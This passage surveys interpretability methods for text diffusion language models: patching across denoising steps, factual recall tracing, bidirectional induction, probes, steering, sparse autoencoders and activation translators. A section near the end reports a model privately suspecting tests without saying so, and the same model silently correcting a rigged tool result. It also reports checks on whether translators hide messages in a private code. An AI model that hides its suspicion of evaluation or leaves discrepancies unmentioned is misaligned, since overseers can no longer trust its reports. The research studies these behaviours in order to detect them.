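Researchers can test these links with ablation. If they replace the previous-token head's output with its average over unrelated texts, the induction head has no record to match, and the model should stop predicting "Lindqvist".

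### What changes on a canvas

Patching itself needs a known sequence of computations and two runs similar enough to compare. Work on autoregressive models usually benefits from three other conditions:

- The causal mask keeps positions before the first changed word identical in both runs, so researchers don't need to patch them.
- The model produces its next token at the last position, so researchers know where to measure the effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, copies activations from a written chain of thought into the last position of a prompt that demands an immediate answer.
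- A single pass is enough to measure the effect on the next token.

None of these holds inside a DiffusionGemma canvas. Changing one word can alter the activations at every canvas position. The answer can appear anywhere, and it can also shift by a position, as in the squares problem. A patch at position 12 would then copy one word's vector into another word's place.

The grid of layers and positions also gains a third axis, the denoising step. A canvas denoised in 12 steps has about 92,000 places to patch, and after each patch the researcher has to run the remaining steps to see the final answer. Testing every place once would take about 600,000 forward passes.

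Random sampling can also make two runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the patch. Using the same random seed gives both runs the same starting canvas. But if the patch changes the entropy at one position, the sampler may keep different tokens, and the difference can spread over later steps. Researchers can average over many seeds or force both runs to keep tokens at the same positions, though forcing them makes the sampler behave less normally.

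Finally, the model may undo the patch. Suppose a researcher changes an activation on step 5 so that the draft answer becomes 9 instead of 8. If the reasoning elsewhere on the canvas still supports 8, the next pass may restore it. A patch with no effect on the final answer could therefore have had a large effect for one step. Measuring the output both right after the patch and at the end would show whether it did. The researcher could also repeat the intervention, as *TRACESTEER* (2026) does when it corrects activations throughout denoising to reduce false statements by LLaDA and Dream.

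In June 2026, Engels and colleagues listed patching across denoising steps as an open problem. The studies of masked models described below avoid many of these difficulties by analyzing a single pass or averaging over steps.

### How masked models look up facts

Causal tracing is a form of patching that damages the subject of a question and then restores activations until the answer returns. Park and Jo (2026) used it in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* to compare LLaDA with Llama 3 8B and Dream with Qwen2.5. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "Lionel Messi" in a question about his team. For the diffusion models, they measured the answer's probability at the first blank after the question.

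All four models had an important early site at the last token of the subject, mainly in the MLPs of the early to middle layers. Restoring activations there recovered less of the answer in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence. Factual recall in the diffusion models therefore seems to happen in the same place but to be spread over more components.

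Park and Jo then changed facts by editing the weights at this site. The edits worked for answers one token long but became much less reliable in the diffusion models as answers got longer. To change Messi's team to "Inter Miami", for instance, they calculated the edit with both words blank, but during generation the model may fill in one word first and then predict the other from a partly filled canvas, which the edit didn't account for. Including partly filled canvases in the calculation restored much of the performance. An intervention that works on one pass can therefore fail on the next, even in a model that never changes a token after placing it.

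*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) repeated the tracing in LLaDA with blanks instead of noise. LLaDA learned by filling in blanks, so they are a more natural way to corrupt its input. Only the answer was blank in the clean run, while the corrupted run also blanked the subject.

| Restored parts of LLaDA | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 0.24 |
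| MLPs in the next eight layers | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Guo and colleagues tested what the first layer's attention contributed by restricting which words the subject's positions could attend to. The attention kept 84% of its effect when these positions could attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for", and 21% when they could attend only to one another. LLaDA therefore adds the wording of the question to the vector for "Messi" in the first layer.

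If "plays for" comes after "Messi", an autoregressive model can't do this and instead combines the subject with the question at a later position. Park and Jo found the same site in both kinds of model, but the vectors there don't contain the same information. A researcher who copies the vector for "Messi" from one question to another in LLaDA also copies part of the original question.

The study by Guo and colleagues also shows a weakness of testing components one at a time. No single MLP layer they tested had an effect above about 0.03, but the eight early layers together recovered 0.78. A researcher who tested only single layers might have concluded that the MLPs hardly mattered.

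### Induction from both sides

A blank in a masked model may have useful text on both sides, so the model could in principle copy from an earlier or later match. Catruna and Radoi (*Induction in Both Directions*, 2026) trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models with the same architecture to test whether this happens. The models had one to three attention layers and no MLPs.

The test sequences contained 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again. Catruna and Radoi hid some tokens in one copy and measured how much the other copy helped the model restore them:

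induction score = average of [ln p(correct token | repeated sequence) − ln p(correct token | unrepeated sequence)]

The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the match came earlier in the sequence and 4.07 when it came later. A score of 4.1 means that repetition made the correct token about 60 times as probable. One-layer models scored close to zero, as expected if the circuit needs one layer to record neighboring tokens and another to find the match.

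In the first layer of the diffusion models, two important heads copied information from neighboring tokens, one from the left and the other from the right. They did this at both the blank and the possible source. Heads in the second layer then matched the two sets of neighbors and copied the source token. In an autoregressive model, the induction head can form its query from the visible current token, but in a masked model every blank has the same embedding, so the model first has to add information about the neighbors to tell blanks apart.

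In simplified two-layer models that scored between 3.5 and 3.9, ablating either first-layer head lowered the score by 1.6 to 2.5. Catruna and Radoi also gave the models conflicting evidence to check that the heads supported separate routes. The blank was between X and Y. Elsewhere, the sequence contained X A Q, which matched on the left and suggested A, and J B Y, which matched on the right and suggested B. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Ablating the left-neighbor head shifted the prediction towards B, and ablating the right-neighbor head shifted it towards A.

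The diffusion models were better at induction than the autoregressive ones only with context on both sides of the blank, when the two-layer models scored 4.39. With only the four tokens immediately to the left of the blank visible, they scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the autoregressive models.

Catruna and Radoi also used patching to show that their models represent how much of the text is blank. With the nearby words held fixed, adding distant blanks made the models' predictions less certain. The researchers then copied the part of an activation that represented the share of blanks from a sequence with many blanks into one with few. This recovered about 40% of the difference in uncertainty on average, with a range of 13% to 88% across six models. A random change of the same size had little effect. They expected only partial recovery because they patched one position, and later layers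 could recalculate the share of blanks from other positions.

If larger masked models do the same, an activation saved at step 3 contains information about how many blanks there were at that step. Patching it into step 9 would make part of the network behave as if there were more blanks than there are, and a change in the answer might be unrelated to the content under study. Comparing two runs at the same step, with the same number of blanks, would avoid this. More generally, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that patching works only when activations are structured systematically enough for the rest of the network to use the replacement.

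It isn't known whether DiffusionGemma has a similar circuit. It is far larger, contains MLPs and began as an autoregressive model, and its noise consists of random tokens instead of blanks. Catruna and Radoi warn that models with this kind of noise may not learn the same induction circuit. A wrong neighboring token could make a head match the wrong token, whereas a blank one only gives it less information.

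### Circuits before and after conversion

A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive model, as Dream was, might keep the original's circuits. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares Dream with its original, Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with its original, LLaMA-2-7B, on four tasks.

- **Indirect object:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
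- **Greater-than:** name a year later than one given earlier in the text.
- **Countdown:** combine numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 8 with 6 × (8 − 4).
- **Infilling:** supply a missing phrase from the words on both sides.

The words before the answer are mostly enough for the first two tasks. Infilling depends on later text, and in Countdown the first number has to fit an expression the model hasn't finished.

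Kong and colleagues used the same blanks and the same denoising schedule in each pair of diffusion runs, so that only the visible words differed. In the greater-than task, for example, they changed the year in the prompt. They estimated each connection's importance with a version of attribution patching, averaged the estimates over the denoising steps and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections in each model.

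They then compared these sets in two ways. The first was their overlap. The second was the average depth of the components involved, weighted by importance:

average depth = Σ (l · A_l) / Σ A_l

Here l is the layer number and A_l is the total importance of that layer's components. The number of shared connections in the table is calculated from the published overlap scores.

| Task | Models | Shared connections out of 1,000 | Average depth, original | Average depth, diffusion |
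|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen2.5 / Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
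| Infilling | LLaMA-2 / DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the original mechanisms when left-to-right processing is enough for a task, and moves computation to earlier layers when the task requires considering the whole text. Results from two tasks fit this conclusion well. In both pairs of models, the important components moved slightly later for the indirect object task and about 12 layers earlier for Countdown.

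Ablation supports both results. Removing the shared connections lowered accuracy on the indirect object task to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, ablating selected components in layers 2 to 8 lowered a diffusion model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%. Dream and DiffuLLaMA solved only 47.7% and 32.2% of the full Countdown set, so the 91.2% baseline presumably comes from problems the model could usually solve.

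The other two tasks fit this pattern less well. The greater-than task also moved several layers earlier, although its answer depends only on preceding text. The size of the shift for infilling is uncertain. The main analysis, which used three denoising steps for Dream, gave infilling an average depth of 3.8, but a separate check gave 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. If the check is right, infilling shifted by about three layers, a smaller shift than in the greater-than task. Overlap doesn't distinguish the two kinds of task either, since Dream shared more connections with Qwen2.5 on infilling than on the indirect object task.

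The overlap figures also depend on the prompts. When Kong and colleagues swapped the names in the indirect object task in a harder way, the number of shared connections rose to about 560, well above the figure for either pair in the table, while the average depths changed much less. A low overlap on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that training replaced a circuit.

The analysis is also limited to problems that both models in a pair solved. On Countdown, these were about 20% of the total, so the results may not describe how the diffusion models solve the problems on which they improved. The conversion changed the training objective, the data and the generation method together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

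Kong and colleagues also applied the logit lens to individual components. A few components in the autoregressive models strongly favored particular names or digits, while such preferences in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out. Park and Jo's results fit this pattern, as does the small effect of single MLP layers in LLaDA. Researchers may therefore need to patch groups of components together, which makes the search much larger.

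The averages can't show when a connection matters. More than 70% of the important components were the same from one denoising step to another, but the connections between them varied more. A connection that is essential on step 2 and inactive afterwards could have a low average and so miss the top 1,000.

### Changing the state between steps

In DiffusionGemma, researchers can intervene across steps by changing the canvas tokens and the self-conditioning vectors, without working inside the layers. They can choose changes with a clear meaning, such as making one word more likely at one position.

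The researchers who repeated the bottleneck experiment used a task with letters. They asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter from A to W, write it, and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. The model usually wrote G and J. They stopped at an intermediate step and increased the probability of another letter, such as H, in the first slot, but kept G as the most probable. They then measured how the probability of each possible second letter v changed:

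response(v) = average over random seeds of [p_changed(v) − p_original(v)]

In one run with extra probability on H, the model's top choice for the second letter changed from J to K one step later, even though G was still its top choice for the first. Most of the other added letters also raised the probability of the letter three places after them. DiffusionGemma can therefore use a lower-ranked candidate to calculate another token on the canvas. Keeping only the top token from each vector would remove that candidate.

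When the researchers also added several letters at once, the matching second letters all responded more often than expected by chance. This suggests that the model can apply the same shift to several candidates in parallel.

They suggest a simple mechanism for this. If the model represents the alphabet as points on a circle, moving three places forward is a rotation by 3/26 of a full turn. Rotation is a linear operation, so rotating a mixture gives the same result as rotating each part and mixing the results:

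R(0.6 · G + 0.4 · H) = 0.6 · J + 0.4 · K

The researchers found no significant effect when the task was to multiply a letter's number by three or to take an absolute value. This fits the explanation, because neither operation is linear on a circle. But the model may have solved those tasks another way, perhaps by settling on the first letter before calculating the second. The parallel computation seems to depend on an unusually convenient task, and the researchers couldn't easily find other examples.

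The experiment also differs from ordinary patching because the researchers chose the new probabilities themselves instead of copying them from another run. It shows that DiffusionGemma can respond to such a mixture, but not that it relies on one in an unmodified run.

They addressed this with the word-level palindrome described earlier, in which "All for one and one for all" gradually replaced "All leaves fall when leaves fall all". Here the model produced both candidates without intervention. The researchers could prevent the switch by removing the probability of the second phrase's words from a certain step onwards. The second phrase therefore had to build up gradually, rather than appear from nothing at the moment it took over.

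This is evidence that the early, lower-ranked phrase mattered. But the sampler draws from the same probabilities, so removing the phrase may have kept it off the canvas whether or not the vectors were important. A stricter test would remove the phrase from the vectors and leave the sampler's probabilities unchanged. Removing an equal amount of probability from unrelated words would also show whether any disturbance is enough to stop the switch.

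The same approach could show whether the disappearing 3 in the number sequence was necessary. A researcher could run two sequences with different starting numbers and copy the temporary digit from one into the other, in both the canvas and the vectors, before the model replaces it with "Gold". If the later terms change to match the copied digit, the model used it to calculate them. If they stay the same, the researcher would still have to check whether the model restored the original digit at the next step.

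## Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and text translators

Activation patching compares two runs that differ in one known way, but on a canvas such runs quickly diverge. Four other methods don't need matched runs, because they use many examples to learn what the vectors inside a model tend to represent. A linear probe tests a vector for one property, steering adds a direction associated with a property, a sparse autoencoder splits a vector into simpler parts, and a text translator describes a vector in words.

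All four methods need activations but no written trace, so they could in principle work on any architecture. Researchers still must choose which activations to use. With an autoregressive model, they usually read activations at the last token and steer them at every new token, often without discussing why. On a diffusion model's canvas, the last position has no special role, and each position has a different vector at every denoising step.

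### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. To detect clickbait, for example, a researcher runs labeled headlines through a model, saves one vector per headline and trains the classifier on those vectors. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), which concerns the detection of false answers, gives the usual formula:

p(property) = σ(w · h_q)

Here h_q is the activation at a chosen layer and position q, w is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A version that takes less compute skips training and sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

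The formula has to be applied at a particular token position. *Prompt Embedding Probes* describes two settings, one where the probe runs before the model writes its answer and one where it reads the second-to-last token afterwards. Both positions are late in the text because causal attention leaves earlier positions with incomplete information, as *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains. In a masked diffusion model, researchers have to test earlier positions too.

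Researchers training probes on a masked diffusion model also have to decide how much of the text to mask. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained probes on LLaDA's activations at masked positions, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the text masked. The probes identified the type of the missing token much better when little was masked, as expected, since the model then has more context. Nonlinear probes showed the same broad pattern, so the drop under heavy masking probably isn't just due to linear probes missing information that is there.

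Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used a probe to test whether six diffusion models that write code represent the correctness of their code. They averaged the activations of all the response tokens instead of choosing a single position. The probe compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing easy problems. At the best layer, its AUC ranged from about 0.68 to 0.82 across the models. It also distinguished programs that differed by a tiny edit, such as `<` changed to `<=`, though less well (0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks).

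The probe added little to the information in the output probabilities. On DiffuCoder, one of the six models, the probe scored 0.842 and the model's average uncertainty about its tokens scored 0.838. That comparison covered only 19 problems, and the researchers picked the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favors the probe. The probe also used activations from the last denoising step, when the program was finished. It is still unknown whether a probe could detect an error early enough for the model to fix it.

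### Steering a text that changes many times

Steering adds a direction v to an activation while the model is running:

h → h + α · v

The number α sets the steering strength, and v is often the same difference of averages that a simple probe uses. In an autoregressive model, steering at every new token adds v once per token. On a canvas that takes 12 denoising steps, steering at every step adds v 12 times at each position, and many of those additions happen before the text there is meaningful.

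A direction that works well in a probe may not be useful for steering. Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder towards the activations of correct programs, and the share of problems it solved fell from 43.3% to 38.8%. Steering towards incorrect programs lowered it to 29.8%, while random directions barely changed it. In a separate test, steering only at blanks left the number of problems solved unchanged at 15 of 30. The researchers suggest that "correct" is too general an instruction, because one program needs a different boundary condition and another needs a new algorithm.

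Steering works better for broad attributes such as topic and sentiment, but the best time to intervene differs between them. Zhou and colleagues measured when features related to an attribute became active during generation. In MDLM, a diffusion model with 124 million parameters, topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the steps, and sentiment features after 23%. Steering topic at every step would therefore mostly disturb text whose topic had already settled.

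Zhou and colleagues divide generation into blocks of steps and set the steering strength in each block in proportion to how much the attribute's features usually grow there:

weight(b) = growth in block b / growth in the block with the most growth

At MDLM's deepest layer, 71% of topic growth happens in the first eighth of the steps, so that block of steps gets a weight of 1. A later block with 7% of the growth would get about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues report that this schedule balanced control and text quality better than constant steering in all four models they tested. The schedule should help most when an attribute forms quickly. If growth were spread evenly, every block would have a weight of 1 and the schedule would match constant steering.

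*TRACESTEER* also treats early and late steps differently. Early steps produce a rough draft in which errors of meaning are more likely, and intervening too much in later steps can spoil text that is already good.

Even with good timing, a direction calculated from clean text may not suit a canvas that is mostly blank. *ILRR* (2026) starts from a reference text that has the desired quality. At each step, it masks the reference to the same degree as the text being generated, runs both through the model and moves the generated text's activations towards the reference's. This keeps the direction matched to the canvas's noise level but requires a second pass through the model at each step. For DiffusionGemma, the reference would need random tokens instead of blanks, and probably suitable self-conditioning vectors.

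### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering directions require someone to choose a property in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features without that choice. It represents each activation as a combination of a few of these features, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize.

Let x be an activation. The autoencoder calculates a strength for every feature and then tries to rebuild x from those strengths:

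f = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · f + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |f_j|

The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes using many features or using them strongly. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. In the Top-K variant, the autoencoder keeps only the K strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. With 16,000 features and K = 80, each activation uses 0.5% of the dictionary. Each feature's direction is a column of W_D, which researchers can use for steering.

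In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B for comparison. They used 150 million tokens of text from the Common Pile, a large open collection. They chose six layers in each model, ranging from layer 1 to 27 in Dream and from 1 to 30 in LLaDA. For each layer they trained autoencoders at six levels of sparsity, with about 16,000 features each.

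For an autoregressive model, researchers usually collect activations from every position of an ordinary text. Wang and colleagues instead masked a random share of each text and trained two kinds of autoencoder, one on activations at masked positions and one on activations at visible tokens. The choice of position matters because the activation at a masked position mainly has to represent a prediction, while the activation at a visible token also represents the word already there.

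Both kinds were trained on the model's activations from a single pass over real text with random gaps. During generation, the model has produced the visible tokens itself and may have filled in the easiest ones first. A feature that looks reliable on the training texts could therefore behave differently on text the model is still generating.

To find out whether people could understand the features, Wang and colleagues had a language model describe each one from the passages that activated it most. The language model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. One feature responded to mentions of the Internet of Things, and its description was right for 13 of 14 passages. Another supposedly responded to the letter "e", and its description was right for only four.

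These scores can make a description look more accurate than it is. The description of a feature for single-letter variables in mathematical notation scored 71%, but only four of the 14 test passages activated the feature, so predicting no activation for all 14 would have scored the same.

### When a lossy copy improves the prediction

Researchers test an autoencoder by putting its reconstruction into the model in place of the original activation. In an autoregressive model this usually makes predictions worse, because the reconstruction loses information. Wang and colleagues measured

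Δloss = loss with the reconstruction − normal loss

and found that in early layers of Dream and LLaDA it could be negative. Some very sparse reconstructions made the models better at predicting masked tokens. The effect was much weaker or absent in the autoregressive models.

The negative values still show that the autoencoders altered the computation, because a perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. As Wang and colleagues allowed more active features, the change in loss generally moved towards zero. The sparse version may lower the loss by removing variation that interferes with later layers, but they didn't test this. For studying the model's normal behavior, a change close to zero is better than one that is as low as possible.

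### Comparing steering in Dream and Qwen

Wang and colleagues also used the features for steering. They had each model continue neutral openings such as "Once upon a time," for 30 tokens while they added a feature's direction. In Dream they added it at every position on each of 30 denoising steps, and in LLaDA only at the remaining blanks. Their score combines two measures:

score = C + 0.3 · P

C is the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept. P is the relative drop in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. P is negative if steering makes the text less fluent. For example, if C is 0.35 and perplexity rises by 35%, the score is 0.35 − 0.3 · 0.35 = 0.245.

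| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, features from blanks | Dream, features from visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream did better at five of the six layers. Wang and colleagues say diffusion models typically have a two- to tenfold advantage in deep layers, but at layer 23 Dream's better score is only 1.6 times Qwen's. At layer 27, most of the gap comes from Qwen's near-failure.

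The researchers also steered Dream more than Qwen. They tried the same range of strengths on both models, but applied the direction 30 times at each position in Dream and once per token in Qwen. The autoencoders learned separate dictionaries, so the concepts differed too. Dream's best score came partly from a fall in perplexity, which isn't always an improvement because repetitive text also has low perplexity.

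Steering can have a weaker effect when the model takes more denoising steps. In one example, Wang and colleagues steered Dream towards words about upper and lower limits. The text kept repeating them with 10 steps, but mentioned an upper limit only once with 50, even though the researchers had added the direction five times as often. The model may correct unnatural text in later steps, much as it could undo an activation patch.

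### Features before and after a token settles

A position's active features can change from one step to the next. To measure this, Wang and colleagues computed the Jaccard similarity between each position's strongest features on consecutive steps. Jaccard similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If each set has ten features and they share eight, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67.

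The researchers ran Dream on 800 grade-school math problems, filling in one token at each of 128 steps. When it filled in tokens in a random order, it solved 8% of the problems, and its features changed little between steps. When it filled in its most certain predictions first, it solved 56% or 59%, depending on how the researchers measured certainty. In those runs, the features at blanks changed more at the beginning and then settled quickly. In the deep layers, the features kept changing after the model had placed a token.

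A token's features in Dream can therefore change after the token is settled, although its strongest feature usually stayed the same. A researcher who reports "the features of token 12" also has to name the step. Wang and colleagues suggest that such changes could help predict which filling order works best, but they compared only three orders. The random order also produced mostly wrong answers, so its quieter features may result from the poor text rather than cause it.

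### From Gemma to DiffusionGemma

The researchers who repeated the bottleneck experiment tested whether probes and steering directions made for Gemma 4 also work on DiffusionGemma. They started with 56 datasets, each labeling texts for one concept, such as whether a headline is clickbait. For most concepts, they trained a probe on up to 1,024 examples and tested it on 256 others. Gemma 4's probes largely kept their accuracy when applied unchanged to DiffusionGemma, with both causal and bidirectional attention.

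New probes trained on DiffusionGemma's bidirectional activations did somewhat better. Bidirectional attention may organize the information more clearly, but DiffusionGemma has also had more training than Gemma 4, which could have the same effect.

For steering, the researchers used 11 concepts, including happiness. They calculated a direction for each concept from the last tokens of contrasting examples. As the model continued a neutral prompt, they added the direction in layers 9 to 19 to generate one text and subtracted it to generate another. A judge who didn't know which was which picked the text with more of the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. Directions from Gemma 4 largely worked on DiffusionGemma as well.

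Both tests used practices carried over from autoregressive models. The probes read the last token of each text, and the texts contained no noise. The researchers added the steering directions to the last 80% of the prompt, so they didn't have to choose denoising steps, and the directions affected the canvas indirectly, through the stored keys and values. The results are weak evidence about whether a Gemma 4 probe would work on a canvas that is mostly random tokens at the third denoising step. A simple way to test this would be to run the same 56 probes on texts with more and more tokens randomized.

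### Does shared origin explain the transfer?

DiffusionGemma began with Gemma 4's weights, so the old probes may work because further training left those directions mostly in place. The researchers acknowledge this limit. They consider their results encouraging for diffusion models made from pretrained language models, which they think developers are more likely to release because the method is efficient.

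Some tools still work after a model is trained further. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on Dream's base version and used them on its instruction-tuned version. The autoencoders worked almost as well as ones trained on the tuned model itself, except at layer 27, the deepest one tested. DiffusionGemma's activations also differ most from Gemma 4's in later layers, so tools built for Gemma 4 are probably least reliable there.

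Models trained on diffusion from the start can't have inherited anything from an autoregressive model. LLaDA is the main large example. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) notes that even LLaDA's instruction tuning used masking, applied only to the response. Autoencoders trained on LLaDA still produced features that worked for steering. At the earlier of the two deep layers, LLaDA scored 0.17 to 0.20 and Llama 3 scored 0.04. Zhou and colleagues also steered MDLM and SEDD, two small models trained from scratch.

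Shared origin is therefore a serious objection to the claim that researchers can reuse Gemma 4's tools on any diffusion model. It doesn't count against the claim that the methods work if researchers train new probes and autoencoders. No one can run the same transfer test on LLaDA, because it was not adapted from an autoregressive model.

The best time to intervene may also depend on a model's origin. In Dream, all the growth in features for topic, sentiment and style came in the last quarter of the steps. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because Dream began as an autoregressive model. In LLaDA, 72% of the growth in sentiment features at the deepest layer came in the first eighth of the steps. An intervention schedule designed for one model would therefore largely miss the period of growth in the other. No one has published similar measurements for DiffusionGemma.

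### Training a model to describe activations

Someone has to work out what each feature of a sparse autoencoder means, whereas text translators turn an activation directly into a description. The two main kinds of translator are activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe it without being asked anything specific.

An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researcher puts an activation into the oracle's input in place of a word and asks, for example, which language the text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained such models on about a million examples, using activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. Training took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the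 standard training data consist of questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and an exercise in predicting the tokens before or after an activation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe in which the oracle receives activations from every layer.

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two language models that Anthropic trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the difference between the two activations:

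loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that this round trip preserves. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is a perfect copy.

The loss doesn't require the text to make sense, and some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be considering at the end of a passage. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that led to accurate copies.

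### Checking the descriptions

The two models could produce a good copy by using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the descriptions carries most of the information. The descriptions generally agreed with features from sparse autoencoders.

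Many details in the descriptions were still false, and more training didn't make false details less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme or recurred at several neighboring tokens. Removing true claims from a description damaged the copy more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

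To see whether a description captured something the model used, the researchers edited it. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". They changed this to "mouse", along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model ended the line in "mouse" or "house".

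A second edit is stronger evidence because it didn't contain the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. But the original behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

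Activation oracles are harder to check. The question suggests possible answers, so an oracle can give a plausible reply without using much information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the original text and answer from that, in which case we learn nothing we couldn't learn by reading the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

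Yes-or-no questions make this easier. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then asks again with the two options reversed. Averaging the two results cancels any tendency of the oracle to favor the option named last.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

The best evidence that translators can reveal a model's unwritten thoughts comes from models that suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, used a translator to describe the activation at each token, and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses. In 7 of those 10 sets, the model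 never wrote that it suspected a test.

No one can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers varied how much the situation should seem like a test. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested increased the number of flags, and steering it away reduced them. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic never increased the number, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

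The method also misses cases. In a scenario about blackmail, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote about it, apparently because they came from only 50 tokens of a long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations but don't measure how strongly the model believes anything.

In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis with sparse autoencoder features supported this. The same technique would suit a diffusion model that settles on its answer before filling in its reasoning.

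### Translators on a canvas

No one appears to have published results for either kind of translator on a text diffusion model or a continuous-thought model. Engels and colleagues list applying a natural language autoencoder to a whole canvas as an open question.

The current training methods assume a model that reads from left to right. Claude Opus 4.5, which writes the summaries, is told that the model sees only the text so far and has to predict what comes next. On a canvas, an activation can also reflect later words, and the model may be using it to fill in the token at that same position. Activation oracles could still learn to predict neighboring tokens, but the model might already see the later ones, so predicting them would no longer test what it expects. Researchers would need new summaries and training tasks based on canvases with different amounts of noise.

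The check for claims that recur at neighboring tokens would also need to change. Such claims are more likely to be true in an autoregressive model, but on a diffusion model's canvas, neighboring positions exchange information in both directions, so one misleading signal might appear at all of them. Also checking whether a claim recurs over several denoising steps might help, although a mistaken early guess can persist too.

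The descriptions also take a lot of compute to generate. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position of a 256-token canvas at each of 12 steps would take about 1.5 million tokens for a single layer. Researchers would have to select a few positions and steps, perhaps those where an answer changes.

DiffusionGemma might be easier to turn into a translator than an ordinary model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed the initial summaries partly because their verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word. DiffusionGemma already takes self-conditioning vectors as input, which Engels and colleagues suggest could help it describe a vector inserted into its prompt. But it has not been trained to take activations from its middle layers as input.

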